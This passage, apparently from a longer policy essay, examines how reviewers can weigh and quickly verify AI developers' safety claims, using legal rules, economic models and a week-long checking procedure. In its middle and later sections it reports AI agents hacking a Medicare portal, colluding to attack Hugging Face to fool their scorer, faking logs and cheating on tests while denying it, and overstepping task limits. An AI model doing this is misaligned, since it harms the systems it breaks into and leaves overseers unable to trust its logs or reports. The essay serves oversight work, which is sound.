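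Recommendations published in California in November 2026 come closest to this. They would allow a restriction on "credible reason," effective immediately while a court reviews it. This appears to be a lower standard than adequate evidence, and a developer could fairly object that a single plausible complaint might meet it. The low standard matters less if the court rules within a week than if it takes three months. The recommendations have no legal force unless the state acts on them.

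Federal law might block a California law that allowed orders to suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new duties on developers on transparency, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. It doesn't list orders to suspend a model, so the California law might survive, although a developer would surely argue otherwise. The leaked version of Anthropic's draft went further and would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin thinks this would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is now. Cimino has since said that Anthropic wants states to keep a role in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down.

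### Europe and Britain

The European Union has already enacted a power of this kind. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and run its own tests on the model. If the tests raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk on a European scale, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it where it considers this necessary and appropriate. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and can make promises the developer offers there legally binding. A developer that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but doing so doesn't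 automatically suspend it.

The word "substantiated" probably rules out acting on a bare accusation. A developer's own detailed test results might meet the standard, especially since the Commission can repeat the tests. But the law isn't designed for emergencies, and it sets no deadline in days for any of these steps. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though lawyers disagree about how far that exemption reaches. The Commission's power is clearest once a model is on sale in Europe, which limits its use in a pre-deployment review.

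*Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by a committee of Britain's House of Commons, addressed verification, evidence before release and the power to stop a model. A committee's recommendations don't bind the government, which normally replies to them within two months.

### What developers have agreed to

In the United States, most government testing of AI models before release depends on the developer's consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these in August 2024 with the center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements let government scientists examine a model before release and tell the developer what they find, but don't give them the power to block the release.

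President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 added to this arrangement without making it compulsory. The law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that the order provides for government access to certain models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. The order expressly rejects mandatory licensing or advance approval. It also calls for a classified process to measure a model's advanced cyber abilities and decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model," according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

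Thirty days is enough to repeat many of a developer's tests, but outsiders can't check results from a classified process. A developer that disputes its score may also have trouble finding out how the government reached it.

A voluntary system can become hard for companies to refuse. By October the administration had a framework for AI models but had not made it public. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asks which models the framework covers, who is allowed to see it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. He calls it a de facto licensing system, regardless of what the June order says. If companies feel unable to release a model without the government's approval, they face a restriction with no stated standard of proof, no time limit and no order to challenge in court. A provisional order under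 the FRONTIER Act would at least have to include written reasons.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is also a set of voluntary commitments. On December 3, the White House announced that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported. The auditors could eventually give reviewers a second source to check a developer's claims against, but an audit of a company's controls won't necessarily test a particular model.

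WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The advice is sensible, but it may lead companies to promise less and word their statements more cautiously, leaving reviewers with less information.

Voluntary restraint can be faster than any of the legal procedures. A developer that believes its own alarming test result can hold a model back the same day, without proving anything to anyone. But if government testers are alarmed and the developer disagrees, the agreements leave the decision with the developer.

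## Sorting a developer's claims by whom they favour

Whoever has the power to restrict a model, whether an official, a judge or the developer itself, will start mostly from what the developer has written about it. A developer's proffer is likely to mix admissions with reassurances and test results with forecasts. These parts deserve different amounts of trust, as in the Mathis proffer in Massachusetts, so the first step is to split the proffer into single factual claims.

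### Splitting up a submission

The reviewer can mark each claim as adverse (it supports restricting the developer's own model) or clearing (it supports releasing the model without restriction). The reviewer can also mark whether the claim is the developer's observation or a prediction, and whether it concerns the model's capability (what it can do), its safeguards (what stops people from misusing it), or its use (what people do with it).

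Suppose that a developer sends this account of a new model, in which all the details are invented:

> In our tests, the model broke into seven of ten practice networks, but our filters stopped 480 of 500 harmful requests. A contractor we hired found a way around the filters in two days. None of the 200 customers in our trial misused the model. Criminals with a model like this could one day shut down a hospital, but we expect most customers to use it to repair security flaws.

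These four sentences contain six claims.

| Claim | Favors | Basis | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model broke into seven of ten practice networks | Restriction (adverse) | Observed | Capability |
| 2. Filters stopped 480 of 500 harmful requests | Release (clearing) | Observed | Safeguards |
| 3. A contractor got around the filters in two days | Restriction (adverse) | Observed | Safeguards |
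| 4. No trial customer misused the model | Release (clearing) | Observed | Use |
| 5. Criminals could one day shut down a hospital | Restriction (adverse) | Predicted | Use |
| 6. Most customers will repair security flaws | Release (clearing) | Predicted | Use |

In the first sentence, the word "but" suggests that the filters make up for the break-ins. Separating the two claims shows that the 500 requests may have had nothing to do with breaking into networks. Claims 2 and 3 describe the same filters, but claim 3 matters more because a serious attacker will behave more like the contractor than like someone who asks once and gives up. For claim 4, the developer knows only that it detected no misuse, and how much that shows depends on how closely it was watching.

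Some claims are hard to mark. The developer might mention the contractor to show that even an expert needed two days, which would make claim 3 a clearing claim. A reviewer can record the fact, mark it both ways, and decide later what it proves. Sorting also exposes gaps in this account, which doesn't mention biological weapons or what would happen if somebody stole the model's weights.

### Why admissions usually deserve more trust

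Courts normally exclude hearsay at trial, but Rule 804(b)(3) of the federal evidence rules makes an exception for certain statements against the speaker's own interest when the speaker is unavailable to testify. The rule, as reproduced in Crushendo's study guide *Federal Rules of Evidence*, covers a statement that a reasonable person would have made only if they believed it, because it was "so contrary to the [speaker's] proprietary or pecuniary interest" or exposed them to legal liability. People sometimes lie to help themselves, but they seldom invent facts that will cost them money or put them in prison.

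A reviewer can borrow this reasoning, although the rule wouldn't apply. In a lawsuit against a developer, the court would admit the developer's own statements under a different rule, which doesn't depend on whether they are trustworthy.

Claim 1 in the invented submission is a statement against interest. It could cost the developer sales and delay its launch, so its staff probably checked the result before reporting it. They had less reason to recheck the flattering result in claim 2. But a damaging statement can still be mistaken. If the practice networks were unusually easy to enter, the developer could sincerely report a danger that doesn't exist.

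The courts have also found that an admission can make the claims around it seem more credible than they are. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car Reginald Harris was driving. He admitted transporting it but said it belonged to Fredel Williamson, and he later refused to testify. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. Harris's account of Williamson's role could have been an attempt to win leniency by blaming someone else. A 2003 draft note on the *Federal Rules of Evidence* summarizes the test as whether a statement is "squarely self-inculpatory."

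Similarly, a developer's admission of the break-ins in claim 1 gives the reviewer no reason to believe claim 2. It may make the whole submission seem honest, which is a good reason to separate the claims before assessing them.

The 2003 note also warns that a court that has already given a statement credit for exposing the speaker to punishment should not count that exposure again as corroboration. According to the committee note on the 2024 amendment to the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, when someone confesses to a crime for which another person is on trial, courts must consider the confession's timing and spontaneity, the speaker's likely motives, and the evidence for and against the confession. The note's example of supporting evidence is evidence that places the speaker near the crime.

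### When a warning is good for business

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 is a hard case for this reasoning. The company said it would not make the model generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The business magazine Entrepreneur reported that the model had found thousands of major vulnerabilities and could exploit critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Anthropic limited access to about 40 companies, including Amazon, Google, Apple and Nvidia, under a program called Project Glasswing.

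Few claims are more against a developer's interests than that its model is too dangerous to sell to the public. When Anthropic made this claim, critics replied that the company stood to gain from it. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused it of "regulatory capture," which usually means bending regulation to suit a company's interests. *Entrepreneur* described the charge as using safety warnings for marketing. Those are separate motives, since a company could want strict rules that burden its rivals without caring about publicity, or the reverse. Perry Metzger, who chairs the policy group Alliance for the Future, said the warning had made hype spread "like wildfire." Trent, in *Anthropic's Mythos*, compared such announcements to catnip for the technology press.

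Others took the claim seriously. Forrest's column for lawyers, *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, argued that such a model's arrival was reason enough to stop dismissing AI as hype. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, accepted that the model could break into almost any computer. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) thought the cybersecurity headlines were too narrow and that policymakers should worry about people losing control of such systems.

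Both sides had a point, but neither the critics' account of Anthropic's motives nor the company's decision to withhold the model could establish what the model could do. A warning can be true even if whoever issues it profits. Withholding the model was better evidence than words alone, because Anthropic temporarily gave up sales to the general public. But it kept some of the world's largest technology companies as users and got a lot of attention, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it lost anything overall.

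Some claims were also easier to check than others. The thousands of vulnerabilities are an observed result, and the owners of the affected software can confirm whether each flaw is real. The claim that the model could disable a hospital is a prediction, and whether it is right depends on the hospital's defenses and on who has access. The charge of hype is stronger against the prediction, because Anthropic could benefit from the publicity for years without anyone proving it wrong. The warning about biological weapons in Entrepreneur's report came from an outside researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, so a reviewer shouldn't count it as the developer's admission.

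Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards. The April warning was about a model without those safeguards, so the release does not by itself show that the warning was a sales pitch. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the public model initially gave weaker help with AI research without notifying users. After strong criticism, Anthropic changed the limit so that users would know when it applied. A reviewer who had tested the model without knowing about the limit could have underestimated its ability.

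An adverse claim therefore deserves extra trust only if the developer lost something by making it. Such a loss is most likely when the claim is specific, concerns the developer's own model rather than AI in general, and reports an event the developer could have kept quiet. Claims 1 and 3 in the invented submission meet this description, but claim 5 doesn't, because a warning about what "a model like this" could one day do does the developer little harm and might even attract customers.

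### Two results from economics

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied how much to believe people who have a stake in the answer. Their paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) describes a speaker who knows something the listener can't check and who can lie without penalty. The speaker and listener both know that the speaker wants a somewhat different decision from the one that would be best for the listener.

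Suppose the right amount of access to a model is on a scale from 0 (no release) to 100 (full release), with every value equally likely. The developer knows the right value but always wants 5 points more. If the reviewer believed the exact figures the developer reported, the developer would add 5 to each one. The reviewer would expect this, so exact figures would be useless.

Vaguer statements can still be believable. In the standard version of Crawford and Sobel's model, a developer that wants a value 5 points above the right one can at best tell the reviewer which of three ranges contains the right value: 0 to 13, 13 to 47, or 47 to 100. The reviewer then chooses the middle of that range. Suppose the right value is 10, so the developer wants 15. If it names the true range, the reviewer chooses about 7. If it names the next range, the reviewer chooses 30, which is further from 15, so the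 developer has no reason to lie. If the developer wanted a value 25 points above the right one, nothing it said would be informative.

The lowest range is the narrowest and the highest is the widest, so an admission that almost no release is safe gives the reviewer more precise information than an assurance that a broad release is fine. This supports giving more weight to claims that count against the developer, even when nobody can check them.

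The model leaves out several things that make honesty more likely than it predicts: a reviewer with access can repeat some tests, a false statement can bring penalties, and a developer that exaggerates will face the same reviewer with its next AI model. But the model also assumes that the reviewer knows which way the developer leans, and the Mythos dispute shows that this isn't always true.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, studied claims that the listener can check. In their models, a seller may stay silent but can't lie successfully. Suppose that five developers have measured how often their safeguards withstand an attack, and the results are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent. If reviewers assume that a silent developer is average, they will assume it scored 50 percent. The two developers with better results will then publish them. The average among the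 remaining three is 30 percent, so the developer with 50 percent publishes too. That leaves an average of 20 percent, so the developer with 30 percent also publishes. Only the developer with 10 percent stays silent, so reviewers should assume that a silent developer has the worst result.

For AI models, this argument breaks down in several places:

- The reviewer may not know whether the developer ran the test, so silence could mean ignorance.
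- Publishing a result can be costly or dangerous, for instance if it explains how to get around a safeguard.
- Developers may disagree about which results are favorable, since a high score for hacking could alarm a regulator but impress a customer.
- There are so many possible tests that a reviewer may not notice a missing one.

A reviewer can fix much of this by asking about each important test by name. The developer can then give the result, say that it never ran the test, or refuse to answer. If it never ran the test, the reviewer learns nothing about the model but knows what evidence is missing. A refusal is more worrying, unless the developer has a good reason not to share the result even privately.

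### Late reports and missing ones

OpenAI's handling of a breach in Australia shows why silence is hard to interpret. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. In the early hours of June 19, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency, then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data.

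OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed on September 15 that the flaw was real.

OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done for up to 54 days, so it couldn't have disclosed the breach, and a reviewer who assumed it was hiding something would have been wrong. It did know for the following 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI says that it wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The reason is plausible, but an agency whose server is still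 vulnerable needs a warning more than a complete report. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in October that it had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026).

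The email mixed adverse and clearing claims. OpenAI admitted that its model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, an admission that was specific and easy for the agency to check. It also wrote that it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records." That could be true, but how much it shows depends entirely on how thoroughly OpenAI had looked. The company offered supporting evidence and a briefing, and a reviewer should accept such an offer on the day it arrives.

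Another disclosure that month came only after Reuters had reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German site. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. An admission of something already public is probably true, but it is little evidence of whether the company would have volunteered it.

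Reports can also suffer because their writers are short of time. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic* in October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he wrote that the company, rushing from one launch to the next, was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed." He also called for safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power.

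Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports any claim by Robinson that the safety reports were false. Bloomberg quotes him calling his former colleagues smart and hardworking. His criticism still matters to a reviewer because hurried staff can honestly report a test they designed badly or miss a failure that a slower check would have caught.

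An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." This claim about safeguards favours OpenAI. It would carry more weight if the company named the models it had held back and gave the dates.

### Penalties for lying without an oath

Lying to a federal reviewer can be a crime even without an oath, under the same Section 1001 that covers applications for drug trials. The maximum prison sentence is normally five years. The section exempts statements that a party or its lawyer submits to a judge in a court case. A developer's unsworn statement to the Commerce Department may therefore carry more criminal risk than a prosecutor's proffer at a bail hearing.

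Section 1001 works less well against omissions. It forbids concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device," but courts have generally required prosecutors to show that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose it. If the developer in the invented submission had reported claim 2 and left out claim 3, everything it reported would have been true. A reviewer can make such an omission riskier by asking whether anyone has ever got around the filters, because the developer must then disclose the contractor's success, refuse to answer, or lie.

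California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by forbidding developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. If the filters guarded against a catastrophic risk, reporting only their successes might be misleading enough to break this law. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

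California can fine developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will let the attorney general sue large developers over false statements and missing reports, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine for a first false statement could cost it less than delaying a major launch by a week. Prosecution and damage to the company's reputation are probably stronger deterrents.

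Both laws also set deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Counting from August 12, a report on the Medicare breach would have been due by August 27 in California and August 15 in New York. But the breach might not have qualified, because the deadlines apply only to especially serious incidents.

A signed certification can make these penalties easier to apply. When a company's statement turns out to be false, each employee may be able to say someone else was responsible for it. That is harder for a named official who asked the people who ran the tests and then certified that the answers were complete. Federal law also allows a written declaration "under penalty of perjury" to replace a sworn one in most settings, without a notary or a hearing. A reviewer could ask for one on the two or three claims that matter most. Like the oaths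 in the Chicago cases, it would do nothing about an honest mistake.

### Does restricting candid developers teach others to say less?

If reviewers act mainly on claims that count against the developer, because those are the easiest to believe, they will restrict the developers that were most honest with them. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. One reports that its model broke into seven of ten networks, and the reviewer delays its release. The other gives a vague account and launches on time. Next year, the first developer will have a good reason to be vague as well.

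Reviewers can partly address this by treating the second developer at least as strictly. A reviewer can remove most of the reward for vagueness by asking both companies about the same tests and counting missing answers against them. The restriction should depend on the danger and on what remains unknown, regardless of how the reviewer found out. A developer that concealed the same result should face a longer restriction, because its other claims are harder to believe.

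A reviewer can also restrict a model without punishing its developer. In US aviation, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a program run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and regulators can still fix the hazard. An AI reviewer could similarly promise not to seek penalties over a failure that a developer reported promptly, while keeping the power to delay the model. This would have given OpenAI a reason to send Australia a short warning in August instead of a fuller account in September.

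These measures work for questions a reviewer knows to ask, but they do much less for remarks that no form requires, such as an engineer's note that the model behaved strangely one night and nobody could explain it. Such remarks may be the earliest sign of a new kind of danger, and a company's lawyers will remove them if each one can stop a launch. A reviewer could agree to use them only to decide what to test next, except when they point to an immediate threat to life. The reviewer would give up some chances to act early, but a reviewer who insists on acting on every such remark will probably stop receiving them.

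## Checking a developer's claims within days

Even a short submission can contain dozens of claims, and a reviewer with a week can check only a few. It is best to start with those that could change the decision. In the invented submission about practice networks, these are the seven break-ins and the contractor's success against the filters. The forecast that most customers would repair security flaws can wait, because checking could not settle it in a week.

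### Six steps for the first week

A reviewer could follow the steps in this table. No law prescribes the steps or their deadlines. Most steps depend on the developer's cooperation, so the reviewer should ask on the first day for all the access they require.

| When | Step | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| First 48 hours | Get the raw results and test settings | Logs of every run, including failures; the prompts, tools, time limits and scoring rules |
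| First 48 hours | Confirm which version the developer tested | A dated list of versions, with identifiers for the one tested and the one due for release |
| First 48 hours | Interview the staff who ran the test | Their names, and permission for them to speak freely |
| Days 2 to 7 | Repeat a sample of the test | The model with its safeguards on and off, computing time, and a sealed environment |
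| Days 2 to 7 | Find one independent source | A tester with its own test, or an outside party with its own records |
| Day 7 | Record what nobody could check | None |

### Raw results and settings

A test score is hard to interpret without the test settings. ExploitGym, for example, measures whether models can exploit known flaws in software. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside group's account of the attack on Hugging Face. A model that scored 60 percent might therefore have solved every solvable task.

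A success in the logs may also be a cheat. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defined cheating as any forbidden or out-of-scope action that a model took to reach its goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. The models often did not admit it when questioned afterward. A reviewer should therefore read several successful runs in full and not rely on a model's own summary.

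Even the logs may contain false entries. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym with agents (models working through tasks on their own) that it had meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some also learned to fake their logs to show a different command from the one they had run. METR found clear fakes in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. These fakes were all small experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Where a claim depends on a log, the reviewer should compare the log with a record that the model couldn't alter, such as network traffic stored on a separate system.

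The developer also chooses which logs to hand over. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To test how complete the larger set was, METR drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. It concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, although gaps within transcripts reduced its coverage of their activity to a little over 90 percent.

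A reviewer can do a smaller version of this in an afternoon by picking 20 runs at random from the developer's computing bills and asking for their logs. If the developer can't produce several of the logs, the reviewer should consider whether other records are missing too.

### Which version, and who tested it

AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, two equally able versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so the gap alone is weak evidence of improvement. But the newer version also completed 3 of 10 attacks on a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done. A reviewer who relied on the older version's results could have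 missed an important ability.

The American and British government testing institutes examined an early version of OpenAI's o1 model and cautioned that an updated version might produce different findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

A developer can also change a model's filters or standing instructions without changing the model itself, as Anthropic did when it initially limited Claude Fable 5's help with AI research without telling users. So the reviewer needs to identify the safeguards as well as the model. If the release version isn't finished, the reviewer can check only the version that exists and should require the developer to report later changes.

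The people who ran the tests can explain what the records leave out. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how OpenAI had assembled the data it provided. A reviewer could ask similar staff which runs they excluded, what they tried that didn't work, and what they would test next with another week. Interviewing them separately helps because a disagreement between them points to a claim to retest. Employees may not answer candidly with a manager in the room, so the developer should agree in writing that they can speak alone and without reprisal.

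### Repeating a sample

AISI's tests of two OpenAI models in November 2026 show how much a well-prepared tester can do in a few days. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made an adverse claim, saying it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical," the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

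AISI ran its own test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. In earlier tests, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that this test was meant to show whether a model could discover a route that nobody had put there. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and a technical fault cut short its twelfth.

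*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. The model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A reviewer could therefore finish a typical run of either model within the first 48 hours, though the older model's would take nearly all of that time. Twelve runs at the newer model's median cost would total about $2,000, which is trivial for a government.

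Preparation took the most effort. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. A reviewer who starts designing a test when the developer's submission arrives will not have a comparable one ready that week. Government testers need to build their tests in advance and keep them secret from developers, who could otherwise prepare their models for the tests.

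Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI also made a setup error, which gave the models more access to the company's internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they started in much the same position as an attacker who already had a foothold inside. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models can work their way through a well-defended network, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside.

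AISI still concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating. That seems reasonable, because the models found their own routes and did original security research. But OpenAI's definition requires an "end-to-end" attack, which arguably includes gaining initial access. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The network also had automated defenses but no security staff watching it, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI then launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help. AISI's runs confirm what the model can do but don't show how much of that ability the public could use.

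To repeat such a test, a reviewer needs a version of the model without its safeguards, which few outsiders can get. The Commerce Department's testing agreements now cover Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. A private evaluator has to negotiate its own access.

Testing a model without safeguards is also risky. OpenAI has described incidents during outside tests of its models. In one, AISI had left internet access on to imitate a real attack. In another, the testing firm Irregular had meant to block internet access, but a configuration error let the models connect. AISI kept the internet off throughout Zero Energy. Even a reviewer in a hurry should have someone who didn't build the test environment check that it is sealed before loading the model.

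### Investigating what nobody can repeat

Some claims are about incidents, which a reviewer can't rerun. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders can learn about an incident in a few days. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, went to OpenAI on July 29 for a planned two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all.

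By the end, they could say roughly how many agents took part, in what order events happened, and what the agents were trying to do. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and wanted to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, not to steal the answers. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assignment.

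METR could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits. The agents made mistakes. For example, one missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR acknowledged that it might not have detected deliberate deception in the analysis.

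The first visit produced a much less complete picture than the published report. METR then had only the transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and it substantially revised its account after each return visit. At first it thought a name that appeared throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project. It learned only on the third visit that the name belonged to an agent. The report came out on August 26, four weeks after the investigators arrived. A reviewer who had to decide at the end of the first week would have had only the early account.

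Even then, METR had not investigated how training produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Those facts may be enough to decide on a provisional restriction.

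### What makes a source independent

A source is independent of a developer if it is unlikely to repeat errors in the developer's account. An outside group that reruns the developer's test with the developer's settings isn't independent in this sense. Practice networks that were too easy to enter will still be too easy, and poor instructions to the model will lead to the same low score. The rerun shows that the developer reported its result accurately, but it adds little evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

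AISI's test was much more independent. OpenAI supplied the model, but AISI supplied the network, settings and scoring, so a flaw in OpenAI's own tests could not have affected the outcome. Two AISI web pages and several news articles describe the outcome, but they all rely on the same runs and so count as one piece of evidence.

The victim of an incident is often the best independent source on what happened. OpenAI told METR that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. Hugging Face, which had its own records and no reason to protect OpenAI, separately reported that it had cut off the agents' access that day. The transcripts matched both accounts. A reviewer can contact an affected organization on the first day, without the developer's permission.

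METR's independence is harder to judge. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted the computing credits. The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, could remove non-public information from the report, and allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some decisions during drafting and editing.

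These terms limited what METR could investigate and publish more than they undermine what it found. Its account of what the agents did that week deserves a good deal of trust, partly because much of it embarrasses OpenAI. The lack of comment on OpenAI's safeguards doesn't mean METR approved of them. A reviewer with legal authority could insist on choosing the questions and having the final say over the text, with an exception for real secrets.

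### When outsiders disagree with the developer

Outside tests don't always support a developer's claims. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was good at "respecting task boundaries." Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests found the model going beyond its assigned tasks. In a supply chain attack, an intruder reaches victims by tampering with software they depend on. Socket, which published the article on its blog, sells protection against such attacks and so has a reason to emphasize them.

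The contradiction is also less direct than it looks, because OpenAI was comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model can overstep its limits less often than its predecessor and still do so dangerously. A reviewer could resolve much of the dispute by asking OpenAI how often each model overstepped and on which tasks. The outside tests do show that the model does not always behave as the company's general praise suggests.

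Critics have also used an incident to question a developer's assessment. In July, Encode's general counsel told Fortune (2026) that an OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack appeared to have met OpenAI's definition of "Critical". Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed, pointing out that the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's specific questions about the models.

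Neither critic had tested the model. METR's later findings complicate their argument, because hundreds of agents had worked together and reached milestones that METR thought no single agent could have reached. The attack was good evidence of what a large group of agents could do, but weaker evidence of what one could do alone. A reviewer should treat an objection like this as a reason to run a test, even when the objector has no data.

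### Recording what nobody could check

METR's report repeatedly distinguishes what OpenAI "stated" from what METR confirmed. For example, OpenAI attested that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and METR wrote only that it had noticed no evidence of redaction. A reviewer should record the same distinction for every important claim.

For the invented submission, one entry might read: "The developer says the model broke into seven of ten networks. The logs match this. We tried to repeat two of the seven break-ins, and both attempts succeeded." Another might read: "The developer says no trial customer misused the model. We have only its word for this. Checking it would require the usage records of all 200 customers." By naming the missing access, reviewers tell the developer what to provide if it wants a restriction lifted and warn later readers that the claim is unconfirmed.

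### Why a short test can miss an ability

When a model fails a test, the reviewer has to ask whether it lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but according to Thesis9, AISI noted that it might have solved it with more time, more computing or different prompts. The Decoder reports that AISI's tests of models with downloadable weights couldn't show whether a model failed because it was bad at hacking or because it lost track of its plan during a long attack. AISI also thought it might have slightly underestimated these models because it had not tuned them for the tests.

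Tools matter as well as prompts. A model that can only write text may fail at a task it could complete if it could run programs and look at the results. A criminal with months may find a better combination of tools and instructions than a reviewer can in a week.

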